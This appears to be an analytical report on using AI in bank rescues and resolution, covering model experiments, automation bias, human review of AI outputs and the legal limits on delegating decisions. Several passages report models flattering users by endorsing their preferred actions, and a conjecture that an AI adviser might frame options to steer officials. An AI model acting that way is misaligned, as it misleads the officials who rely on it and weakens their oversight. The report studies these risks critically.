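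In the cash-management test, the number of matching answers fell from ten to nine to eight as the problems became more complicated. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the fund game, where the model's answers varied only when the choice was close. Officials in an emergency would be most likely to want advice on close choices, and they could treat variation in the answers as a warning. If a system recommends a rescue in 60 runs out of 100, that split is a better guide to how close the choice is than any single confident answer.

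Wording can also change the result. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the prompt and called the options "Action A" and "Action B", fewer of the language-model investors chose the equivalent of redeeming, even though the payoffs were the same. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious and that mentioning money triggers this caution, but they did not test this explanation. A version of the prompt that described the scenario in ordinary language, without formulas, produced about the same results as the original.

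More troublingly, AI systems are also sensitive to what the user seems to want. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) cites research in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved harm or deception. A minister who already favours a rescue might therefore get a more favourable analysis of it than one who doesn't. An authority could test for this by submitting the same case twice, once from an official who wants to lend and once from an official who wants to refuse.

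### Comparisons with people

In that paper's own experiment, on investment fraud, the models detected fraud better than people did and were less swayed by investors who had already made up their minds. A general tendency to agree with users therefore need not carry over to every financial question. Fraud may be a favourable case, because whether a fund is fraudulent is a question of fact that arithmetic and public registers can help settle. Whether to rescue a bank is partly a choice between aims, so a model has fewer facts to support its position when an official disagrees.

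Direct comparisons of AI models with experienced professionals are rare. One of the best known, a University of Chicago working paper, claimed that GPT-4 could predict changes in companies' earnings from their accounts better than financial analysts. Sisodia (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* that the paper was withdrawn after a co-author reported problems replicating the results. Tests against the Fed's past decisions do compare models with experienced officials, but they treat whatever the officials decided as correct.

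Some of these results will stay relevant longer than others. The hot stove effect follows from the update formula, so it would affect any system that learns from its own results in this way and gradually stops experimenting, however much computing power it has. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and R1, so an authority should repeat the tests of those models before relying on the results. Newer models may well avoid the mistakes in the cash-management problems. The split among investors in the fund game is more likely to persist, because investors cannot work out what the others will do through better arithmetic.

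The AI investors in the simulated markets also have more autonomy than firms have usually allowed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Sisodia cites, firms described only 2 percent of their AI uses as fully autonomous, while 55 percent involved some automated decision-making. People who could overrule the software might stop a run among AI investors, or they might join it.

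None of these experiments had an AI system close a bank, choose between bids for one, or decide on an emergency loan. The cash-management test is closest to an authority's daily work, but its problems are short enough to solve on paper. An official in a bank run would face disputed valuations and missing data, and would have to persuade several other authorities. A simulated bank failure could include all of these difficulties, and experienced officials could work through it under the same time limit as the model. Their answers would show how much people disagree on the same case, which an authority needs to know before judging whether a model's answers vary too much.

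## Whether human review keeps people in charge

Most authorities that use AI promise that a person will make the final decision. US regulators gave GAO that assurance about their own systems, and central banks expect the same of the firms they supervise. ETV Bharat's *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight* (2026) reports that in August 2026 India's central bank governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks to build "meaningful human oversight", with people able to explain, intervene and override. He also warned that human judgement could erode as banks adopt AI.

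Human review is useful only if reviewers reject bad recommendations and accept good ones. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with doctors, judges, recruiters and lenders. Few of these studies include bank supervisors, so applying the results to a bank failure takes some inference.

### How advice could become a decision

Danielsson and Uthemann think that limiting AI to advice may be "wishful thinking". They start with routine work at a financial authority, such as checking whether banks comply with rules, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little damage. The system does well, so officials stop checking it closely and managers give it harder tasks. As it takes over more of the work, the authority comes to depend on it and fewer people can produce a rival analysis. In a crisis, the system compares many possible responses, using a model of the financial system that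 officials may not understand, and presents them with one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Officials can still reject both, but nobody has a third option ready. In *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor* (2024), Danielsson calls such a system a "shadow decision-maker".

There is some evidence that people become less careful when an AI system performs well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters given a high-quality AI system were less careful in reading job applications, and performed worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. But Danielsson and Uthemann's argument also assumes that trust spreads from easy tasks to hard ones, and people may be more selective than that. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*,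 Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from a larger experiment with banking and recruitment professionals. The interviewees were willing to rely on AI to analyse data, less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge an applicant's softer qualities.

Some institutions are cutting staff or considering it. HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will shrink its back offices, and Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15 percent of its corporate function roles by 2030, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Among authorities, the FDIC's resolutions division shrank in 2025, but there is no evidence that AI replaced the people who left. In a 2023 keynote speech, Danielsson predicted that authorities would have fewer but more highly skilled staff. A small team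 of experts might review a system better than a large team of novices. But authorities have difficulty finding such experts because they compete for them with banks, which have more money, as the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) points out.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that the system might deliberately frame the options to keep officials from making an inferior choice, and they note that human advisers do the same. This is conjecture, since no one has shown an AI system doing it to a financial authority. The research on models that endorse what their users already want points to a different danger, that the system will make the minister's favourite option look like the sensible one. Either way, officials could ask for the best case for each of several options, and for the facts that would change the ranking.

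AI may also influence a decision when nobody has approved its use. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, lists unauthorised staff use of ChatGPT or Claude as a risk and thinks organisations cannot prevent it entirely. A governor choosing between three options in a memo may not know that a chatbot wrote the list. Danielsson warned in an earlier column, *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, that senior decision-makers may be the last to find out.

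### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act names it as a risk to human oversight, a provision that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines. One of the clearest demonstrations of the bias is a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and 45 percent among the most experienced.

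Conversely, people often discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes it and automation bias as part of the same literature. Which of the two appears depends on the task, the people and what they have seen the system do.

The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues is unusually relevant because half of its 1,411 participants worked in banking, in Italy or Germany. Each banker chose one loan applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum in a game, seen it triple, and decided how much to pay back. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The other participants, who worked in recruitment, chose people for an arithmetic task.

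Some participants decided alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI systems. One system did not use gender or nationality, while the other did, and the researchers warned participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Yet those who saw grades chose an applicant with a clearly higher grade only about 55 percent of the time, and they earned no more than those who decided alone.

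Participants followed the discriminatory system about as readily as the fair one. Those without AI slightly favoured women, but those who used the discriminatory system favoured men, even though they disregarded much of the useful advice. The systems may have performed better than they would in a real bank, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same applicants. Feedback on their choices would also have helped participants learn when to trust the advice, but they got none.

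Some reviewers are able to catch a system's mistakes. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a US child-welfare hotline where a software fault had displayed wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family and did not depend on the score alone.

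Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, while the rest did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the researchers tried to explain the difference by adding details from case reports, such as whether a defendant was homeless, to a statistical model. These details helped the model predict the better judges' decisions but not the others'. The better judges had apparently used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, so the value of human review depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what else they know.

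### Teams against the better of the two

An AI system with a human reviewer can do better than a person working alone and still do worse than the AI would have done by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores.

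The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. The review gives an example in which the same researchers ran the same kind of test on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
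| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can probably tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. If this holds for banks, officials would be good reviewers of decisions they already make well and poor reviewers of the ones they most want help with.

Most of those experiments predate current AI systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that teams were improving. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, teams did worse than the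 better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The exact figures could change, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any one job.

If the law requires an official to decide, the comparison that matters is between officials with and without AI advice, and both reviews suggest that the advice usually helps. If the authority could let the system act alone, it needs to know whether adding an official would improve the result. On average in these experiments, adding a person did not.

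In the earlier review, people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, usually after seeing a complete answer from the AI. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this could reflect other differences between the studies. When a bank fails, for example, software could calculate the cost of each bid while officials examine the largest loans, instead of officials only reviewing a finished recommendation.

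### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 claims for insured deposits and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. A reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors, or 15, and leaves 35. She also wrongly overturns 2 percent of the 950 correct answers, or 19. There are now 54 errors, so her review has made the error rate slightly worse, at 5.4 percent. To lower it, she would have to catch more errors than the 19 she introduces, which means more than 38 percent of the original 50.

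In general, let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct answers she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > w × (1 − e), or c > w × (1 − e) ÷ e.

If w stays at 2 percent, the catch rate she needs rises quickly as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Catch rate above which review helps |
| --- | --- |
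| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | No catch rate is high enough |

A reviewer who was useful when the authority bought the system could therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if she works the same way. She would also see fewer errors, which would probably make it harder to stay alert for them.

The calculation treats every error as equally bad. If each error she catches would have cost five times as much as each one she introduces, she needs to catch only 7.6 percent of the system's errors when its error rate is 5 percent. Such a difference in cost is realistic for deposit claims, because recovering a large overpayment may take a lawsuit, while delaying a correct payment by a day costs much less.

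The authority can also choose what she reviews. Suppose the 100 claims the system rates with the lowest confidence contain 25 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only those, with the same skill as before, she catches 7.5 errors on average and introduces 1.5. The total falls from 50 to 44 after she reviews a tenth of the claims. This fails if the system gives its worst mistakes high confidence ratings, so she should also check a random sample of the rest.

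An authority can measure reviewers' catch rates by planting errors among real claims and correcting any that reviewers miss before money is paid out. It needs to plant a fair number, because even with 100 errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 38 percent would usually find between 29 and 47. Managers can learn very little from a low override rate, because it could mean that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions.

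Few governments ask for such measurements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security. Agencies adopt faulty tools because they expect a person to correct the errors, and agencies and vendors can then blame that person. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval.

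The hotline staff and the better judges show that review can work, so Green's general verdict may be too pessimistic for well-informed specialists. His demand for evidence is still easy to defend, and a US bank regulator's November 2026 framework also gives little weight to rubber-stamp approval. A deposit insurer could run the planted-error test on old claims in a few weeks. Testing reviewers on closures or rescues would require simulated cases, and experts might still disagree about which answers were wrong.

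### Losing the skill to disagree

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, but people need the practice of routine work to stay good at handling those cases.

A study of colonoscopies suggests that people who use AI can become worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. It also measured visual detection, which may fade faster than the ability to judge whether a bank's plan makes sense.

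People who rely on AI may also never learn a skill. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students who used a version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A new bank examiner who receives a finished summary of every loan file might miss the practice that would teach her to spot a false summary. The authority could have her read some files before showing her the summaries.

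Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not cover longer-term effects such as skill retention. This is a serious gap for resolution authorities, whose staff already struggle to stay in practice because bank failures are so rare. The United States had none in 2021 or 2022. If AI made this problem worse, an authority would take years to notice and might find out during the next crisis.

### What a reviewer needs, and what a crisis weekend does to it

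*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects several remedies for weak oversight. Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the system's, have a manageable workload, and give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. Their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and overruling it should not hurt their careers. These measures are feasible in an office that handles a steady stream of claims, but each is harder to carry out during a bank run.

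| What the reviewer needs | How an authority can provide it | What happens on a crisis weekend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent information | Direct access to loan files, payment data and the bank's staff | The reviewer and the system may both depend on the failing bank's own figures |
| Time | Few cases per reviewer, and no action until she answers | Withdrawals wait for Monday morning, so delay has consequences too |
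| Authority | Power to reject a recommendation without harm to her career | Her objection may undo a deal that several other authorities have already accepted |
| A second analysis | A team that records its answer before it sees the system's | Negotiations with bidders and ministers occupy the same experts |
| Practice | Regular cases and exercises without AI | Few of the people in the room have handled a large failure before |

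Signature Bank shows why the information a reviewer has matters most. If an official had checked an AI recommendation against the bank's own reports the day before it closed, the two would have matched because both were based on the same wrong figures. She would have learned more by calling the New York Fed, which had been refusing some of the bank's loans as collateral.

A second analysis takes the most staff, but it does the most to prevent automation bias. Suppose a valuation team writes down that a bank's loans are worth between $8.2 billion and $8.8 billion, and then opens the system's estimate of $9.4 billion. Officials would know to investigate the gap before Monday. If the team had seen $9.4 billion first, it might have settled on $9.1 billion and noticed nothing odd. A team with little time could value only the ten largest loans and still catch a big mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann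 recommend running AI systems from several vendors on important questions. This is quicker, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

Authorities can prepare for some of this by naming reviewers who take no part in the negotiations, giving them their own data feeds, and holding an annual exercise in which the AI system is unavailable or wrong. They should also agree beforehand on what to do if the reviewer still disagrees with the system's recommendation when time runs out. They could take whichever step is easier to reverse, such as making an overnight loan against good collateral instead of closing the bank. That would sometimes keep an insolvent bank open for another day, at the expense of the uninsured depositors who stayed.

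### Legitimacy

Supporters of human review can accept all of this and still want a person to decide. Error rates measure whether decisions are correct, but people who lose money because of a decision also care who made it and whether they can hold that person to account. If a reviewer adds four errors per thousand cases, an authority might reasonably accept them to keep a person accountable for each decision.

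The argument is strongest in large crises. Resolving one can mean changing the law over a weekend or shifting losses between groups of citizens, and Danielsson and Uthemann argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to do that. They describe ministers, supervisors, central bankers and private firms in one room, sharing confidential information and revising their aims as they talk. In Sweden, the opposition's support for the guarantee helped to make it credible, and no calculation could have replaced that support. Danielsson adds that a group with varied experience can reach sounder decisions than a single system with one view of the world. One can also ask people how they would handle a hypothetical crisis, and why, before giving them such power, and dismiss them if they later do badly.

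An official's signature alone does little to keep people in charge. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an official can keep formal responsibility while the system shapes her attention and confidence. It also considers whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. By that standard, a depositor whose claim was wrongly refused gains more from a quick appeal to someone with time to read the file than from an official who approved 400 refusals in an afternoon. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

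In a bank rescue, a legitimate decision and an accurate one require much the same preparation. A minister who commits public money will have to explain to parliament why she did not let the bank fail. She can do that only if someone other than the AI system has worked out what failure would have cost and told her before she signs.

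## Who has the legal power to decide, and who answers for it

A minister, central bank or deposit guarantor can approve a bank rescue only if a law gives them that power. Even an AI system that predicted every bank failure correctly would need legal authority before its output could close a bank or commit public money.

Even a perfect prediction of a decision's effects would not settle who should bear the losses. When US authorities guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, they moved a loss now estimated at $16.7 billion from uninsured depositors to the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC charged 110 other banks to refill the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). In Switzerland, Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares while the holders of 16.5 billion francs of its riskiest bonds got nothing, although bondholders normally rank ahead of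 shareholders.

### The votes behind the American exception

Under the U.S. Code, the authorities can use the systemic risk exception, as they did in 2023, only if the FDIC's board and the Fed's Board of Governors each recommend it in writing, by a vote of at least two thirds of their members. With every seat filled, that means four of the FDIC's five directors and five of the Fed's seven governors. The Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and determine that following the least-cost test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. The President has no vote but can dismiss a Secretary who goes against his wishes.

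The Secretary then has three days to notify committees in both houses of Congress and explain the basis for the decision. GAO reviews that basis and how the decision is likely to affect the behavior of banks and uninsured depositors. The Congressional Research Service reports that a new law widens GAO's review and requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

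In March 2023 the FDIC's board worked from an eight-page staff memo, which the agency's general counsel signed at 4:51 p.m. on a Sunday. *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Tetrick, 2023) reported that industry deposits had fallen by 2.6 percent in a year, the sharpest drop since at least 1974, and that banks had $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities. Tetrick wrote that a least-cost resolution would "almost surely have major systemic effects", but he did not estimate how many banks would fail or how likely that was. The memo also covered First Republic. Staff thought regulators might close that bank the same day, but it stayed open for another seven weeks.

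A model could have supplied the missing estimate, but under the current statute its output could only have gone into the memo, because the law requires votes by board members and a determination by the Secretary. The FDIC's board did delegate some tasks that Sunday, letting the chairman, or someone he named, send the recommendation and letting staff carry out the guarantee. But any sale or other transaction still required a two-thirds vote of the board.

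The FDIC has more freedom to use software for the ordinary least-cost comparison, which Congress assigned to it as an institution, in its "sole discretion". It could probably let a program do the comparison if it adopted the result as its own. It must still document its assumptions about interest rates and asset recoveries, and keep the record for at least five years. But Congress also provided that no other law lets the FDIC break the least-cost rules unless that law refers to them directly, so a general statute allowing agencies to decide by AI would not let a system invoke the exception.

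Some members of Congress want stronger evidence before officials use the exception. A bill that a U.S. House committee reported in the 2023–2024 Congress would have changed the requirement from an action that "would" avoid the harm to one that "can be shown to" avoid it. It would also have required the Secretary to document the data and empirical analyses behind the decision. Such a law would give officials good reason to commission a model's estimate and make it harder for them to act against it.

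### Europe's limits on passing on discretion

EU law has restricted the transfer of decision-making power since 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left private-law bodies to run a scheme for subsidising scrap metal and work out what each steelmaker owed. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill and won. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, now known as the Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the other body's choices would then replace its own.

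The High Authority had issued the bill itself, but it told the court that it had adopted the Brussels bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The court treated that as a real transfer of power. The doctrine concerns delegation to bodies, so an authority could argue that software is only a tool. But a commissioner who approved a rescue because an AI system recommended it, with no means of checking the figures, would be in much the same position as the High Authority.

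The court later accepted limited discretion. In 2012 the EU gave its securities regulator, ESMA, emergency power to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). The United Kingdom challenged this power and lost in January 2014. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not adequately addressed. It also had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months. An AI system that could impose a one-day ban under similarly tight conditions would be easier to defend in court than one that chose which banks to save.

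The Meroni doctrine also shaped the way the euro area resolves large banks:

- The European Central Bank usually declares that the bank is failing or likely to fail.
- The Single Resolution Board checks that no private solution is available and that resolution is in the public interest. It then adopts a resolution scheme, which sets out what will happen to the bank.
- The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts. It can also ask the Council, which represents national governments, to object on certain grounds.
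- National authorities carry out the scheme.

Even with the 24-hour limit, a scheme needs the Commission's endorsement, not just the absence of a veto. The Court of Justice ruled on this in June 2024, in a case about Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that the Board had sold to Santander for one euro in 2017. Investors had sued the Board, but the court held that they had challenged the wrong act, because the Board's scheme had no binding force until the Commission endorsed it. An AI system could draft such a scheme, but under this ruling it would bind nobody without that endorsement.

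EU data protection law also generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless that person consents, a contract makes them necessary or a law authorises them with safeguards. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A deposit guarantor whose staff nearly always followed a program's recommendations on customers' claims could fall under the same rule, even if its manual required human approval. The rule protects only individuals, so a bank facing closure could not rely on it.

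### Reasons that a court can check

EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts, so that the people affected can decide whether to challenge them and judges can review them. American courts, following a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. It would therefore be too late for a specialist to explain the model's output at trial. If officials acted only because a system gave a bank a high risk score, they would have to defend relying on that score.

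Mustacchi argues that central banks should be able to reconstruct how AI contributed to a decision. The record should show what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She is writing about monetary policy, where few people can sue over a decision. Such records would matter even more in resolution, where shareholders and creditors lose identifiable sums and may sue.

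The Credit Suisse bondholders are the clearest example. They held AT1 bonds, which count towards a bank's capital because the bank can write them off in circumstances that the contract defines. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government added an article to an emergency ordinance that let the supervisor, FINMA, order a write-off, and FINMA did so the same day. About 3,000 investors appealed, in roughly 360 cases.

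In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in the first of those cases. According to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the event the contract required had not happened. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state's support had supplied cash without directly affecting its capital. The court also found that taking property on this scale needed a clear basis in law, that the provisions FINMA relied on were too vague, and that the new article in the ordinance was unconstitutional.

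The judgment did not depend on whether the write-off helped to save the bank, so the order would have had no legal basis even if a model had correctly shown that UBS would have withdrawn without the write-off. A program also could not have avoided the dispute just by checking the contract, because FINMA and the court disagreed about whether this kind of state support met its conditions.

FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the other cases are on hold until the ruling on the order becomes final. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports that the appeal was still open in March 2026, when that court refused to let three investors see records of talks between FINMA and UBS. An authority that used AI in a rescue could expect similar requests for the system's inputs and logs, and similar arguments for keeping them secret.

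Even if the bondholders win the appeal, they may wait a long time for money. The lower court has revoked the order but has not yet decided whether to reverse the write-off, and Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) says it is unclear who would pay any compensation. Bondholders have also sued in New York and sent Switzerland at least five notices of dispute, according to DLA Piper (2025). The takeover went ahead in 2023. Judicial review comes too late to decide whether a rescue happens, though it can still settle who should have paid for it.

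### When the law bends

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues that this sort of conflict is built into finance. In "A Legal Theory of Finance" (2013), she describes the financial system as a web of legally binding promises to pay. In a severe panic, people cannot keep all of these promises, and enforcing every one would bring the system down. Authorities therefore relax the rules, especially for the institutions at the centre, whose failure would threaten everyone else, but keep enforcing them against borrowers at the edge. In 2008, the largest American banks got guarantees while lenders continued to foreclose on homeowners.

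The history of the systemic risk exception supports part of her claim. The Congressional Research Service counts six uses:

| Use | What the FDIC offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachovia | Partial guarantee of $312 billion of assets, to support a sale to Citigroup | Wells Fargo bought the bank without FDIC help |
| Citigroup | Partial guarantee of $306 billion of assets | The guarantee never paid out, and the government earned income |
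| Bank of America | Partial guarantee of $118 billion of assets | The bank paid a fee to cancel it |
| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees of new bank debt and of large business accounts | The debt part made money and the accounts part lost some |
| Legacy loans | Partial guarantee for buyers of old bank loans | It never got past a pilot |
| SVB and Signature | Protection of all deposits | A projected cost of $16.7 billion |

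Congress had meant the exception for resolving failed banks, but none of its first five uses involved a bank in receivership. Officials even used it to justify programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to receiverships and created a separate procedure for future debt guarantees. In 2023 the authorities stayed within the narrower rule. Swiss officials went further than the Americans, and a court has since found that the Swiss officials broke the law.

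A system told to follow the rules as written would probably have refused the broad guarantees of 2008. Some would see that as a strength, since Pistor's account implies that flexibility favours the powerful. Others would say the refusal could have deepened the crisis. But a system allowed to bend the rules would be choosing whose contracts to honour. Legislatures sometimes approve such choices afterwards or write them into new law, as Congress did in 2010, but someone has to defend the choices to the legislature to win that approval.

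### Robodebt: an unlawful rule at scale

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The scheme relied on a fixed formula, not AI. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the formula calculates that she was overpaid A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing.

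Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

For years, none of the many people running or overseeing the scheme had to answer for whether it was legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary on the Australian bank regulator's website, the inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. It also found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator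 and the appeals tribunal had not hindered the scheme.

Repaying and compensating people has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The Conversation reports that the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million. A court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

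Paying insured depositors also means applying one formula to many thousands of people. A deposit insurer can easily check the arithmetic, but a check like that would have found nothing wrong with Robodebt, because the program did what its designers intended. Someone independent has to confirm that the formula matches the statute before the first payment. The Robodebt inquiry recommended that departments give people a clear way to seek review, and that they publish their business rules and algorithms so outside experts could examine them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

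### An AI system on a Kazakh board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appears to have gone further than any central bank. In October 2025 it presented an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). The system analyses rules, documents and board decisions going back to 2008. SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election in September and the end of the year, according to the fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

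The vote's legal standing is doubtful. Kazakh company law allows only individuals to be directors and forbids them to transfer their functions to anyone else (Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies*). *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) reports that the fund defended the appointment by citing its own statute, under which the government elects the board as sole shareholder. Ospanov, a lawyer at a Kazakh firm, replies that the government's power to elect directors does not change the rule about who may be one.

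He also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes without gathering. This is a practical problem because the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 that way. If an employee uploads the papers, sets up the system and signs for it, a court might decide that the employee cast the vote.

A legal challenge seems unlikely for now. Only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can bring one, and the sole shareholder appointed SKAI. Ospanov still advises investors dealing with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. SKAI could not compensate them, since it has no property and no legal liability. On a board of eight, its vote matters only when the human directors are closely divided. In Abu Dhabi, International Holding Company avoided most of these problems by giving its AI system an observer's seat,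 from which it can advise the board during meetings.

### Could a legislature authorise a system?

Supporters of delegation can reasonably reply that nobody elects central bankers either. Legislators give them a mandate, such as stable prices, and deliberately keep politicians out of individual decisions. If voters can accept that, a legislature could give a mandate to a tested AI system and hold the authority that runs it responsible for the results.

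Some countries already let computers make official decisions. Australian social security law treats the output of an approved program as the decision of the official in charge, though this provision did not make income averaging lawful under Robodebt. Since 2017 German law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if another law permits them and the decision involves no discretion. Without such a law, the output may have no legal effect. In Australia, a man paid the reduced tax bill stated in a computer-generated letter, but a court held in 2018 that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

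Central bank independence is a weaker precedent for delegating rescues than for delegating interest rate decisions. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should hand a task to an independent agency only if they can specify the goal, and that the agency should not make large choices about who gains and who loses. Lending against government bonds on published terms comes close to meeting both conditions, but deciding whether bondholders or taxpayers should pay for a failed bank does not, and this is true for a person or a program.

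Officials decide questions their mandate leaves open as they arise, and legislators can summon them to explain their decisions. When an AI system does the job, its engineers and managers settle many of these questions in advance by choosing its instructions and training data. A law could make a named official answer for those choices, but that official would need the power to inspect the system and switch it off.

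Ordinary legislation cannot remove some obstacles. The US Constitution requires people who exercise significant federal authority to hold properly appointed offices, and a program cannot hold an office. Congress could probably let software apply a rule that an officer had adopted, but giving software the Treasury Secretary's power to make the final determination would invite a constitutional challenge. In the EU, the Meroni doctrine rests on the treaties, so a regulation could not override it.

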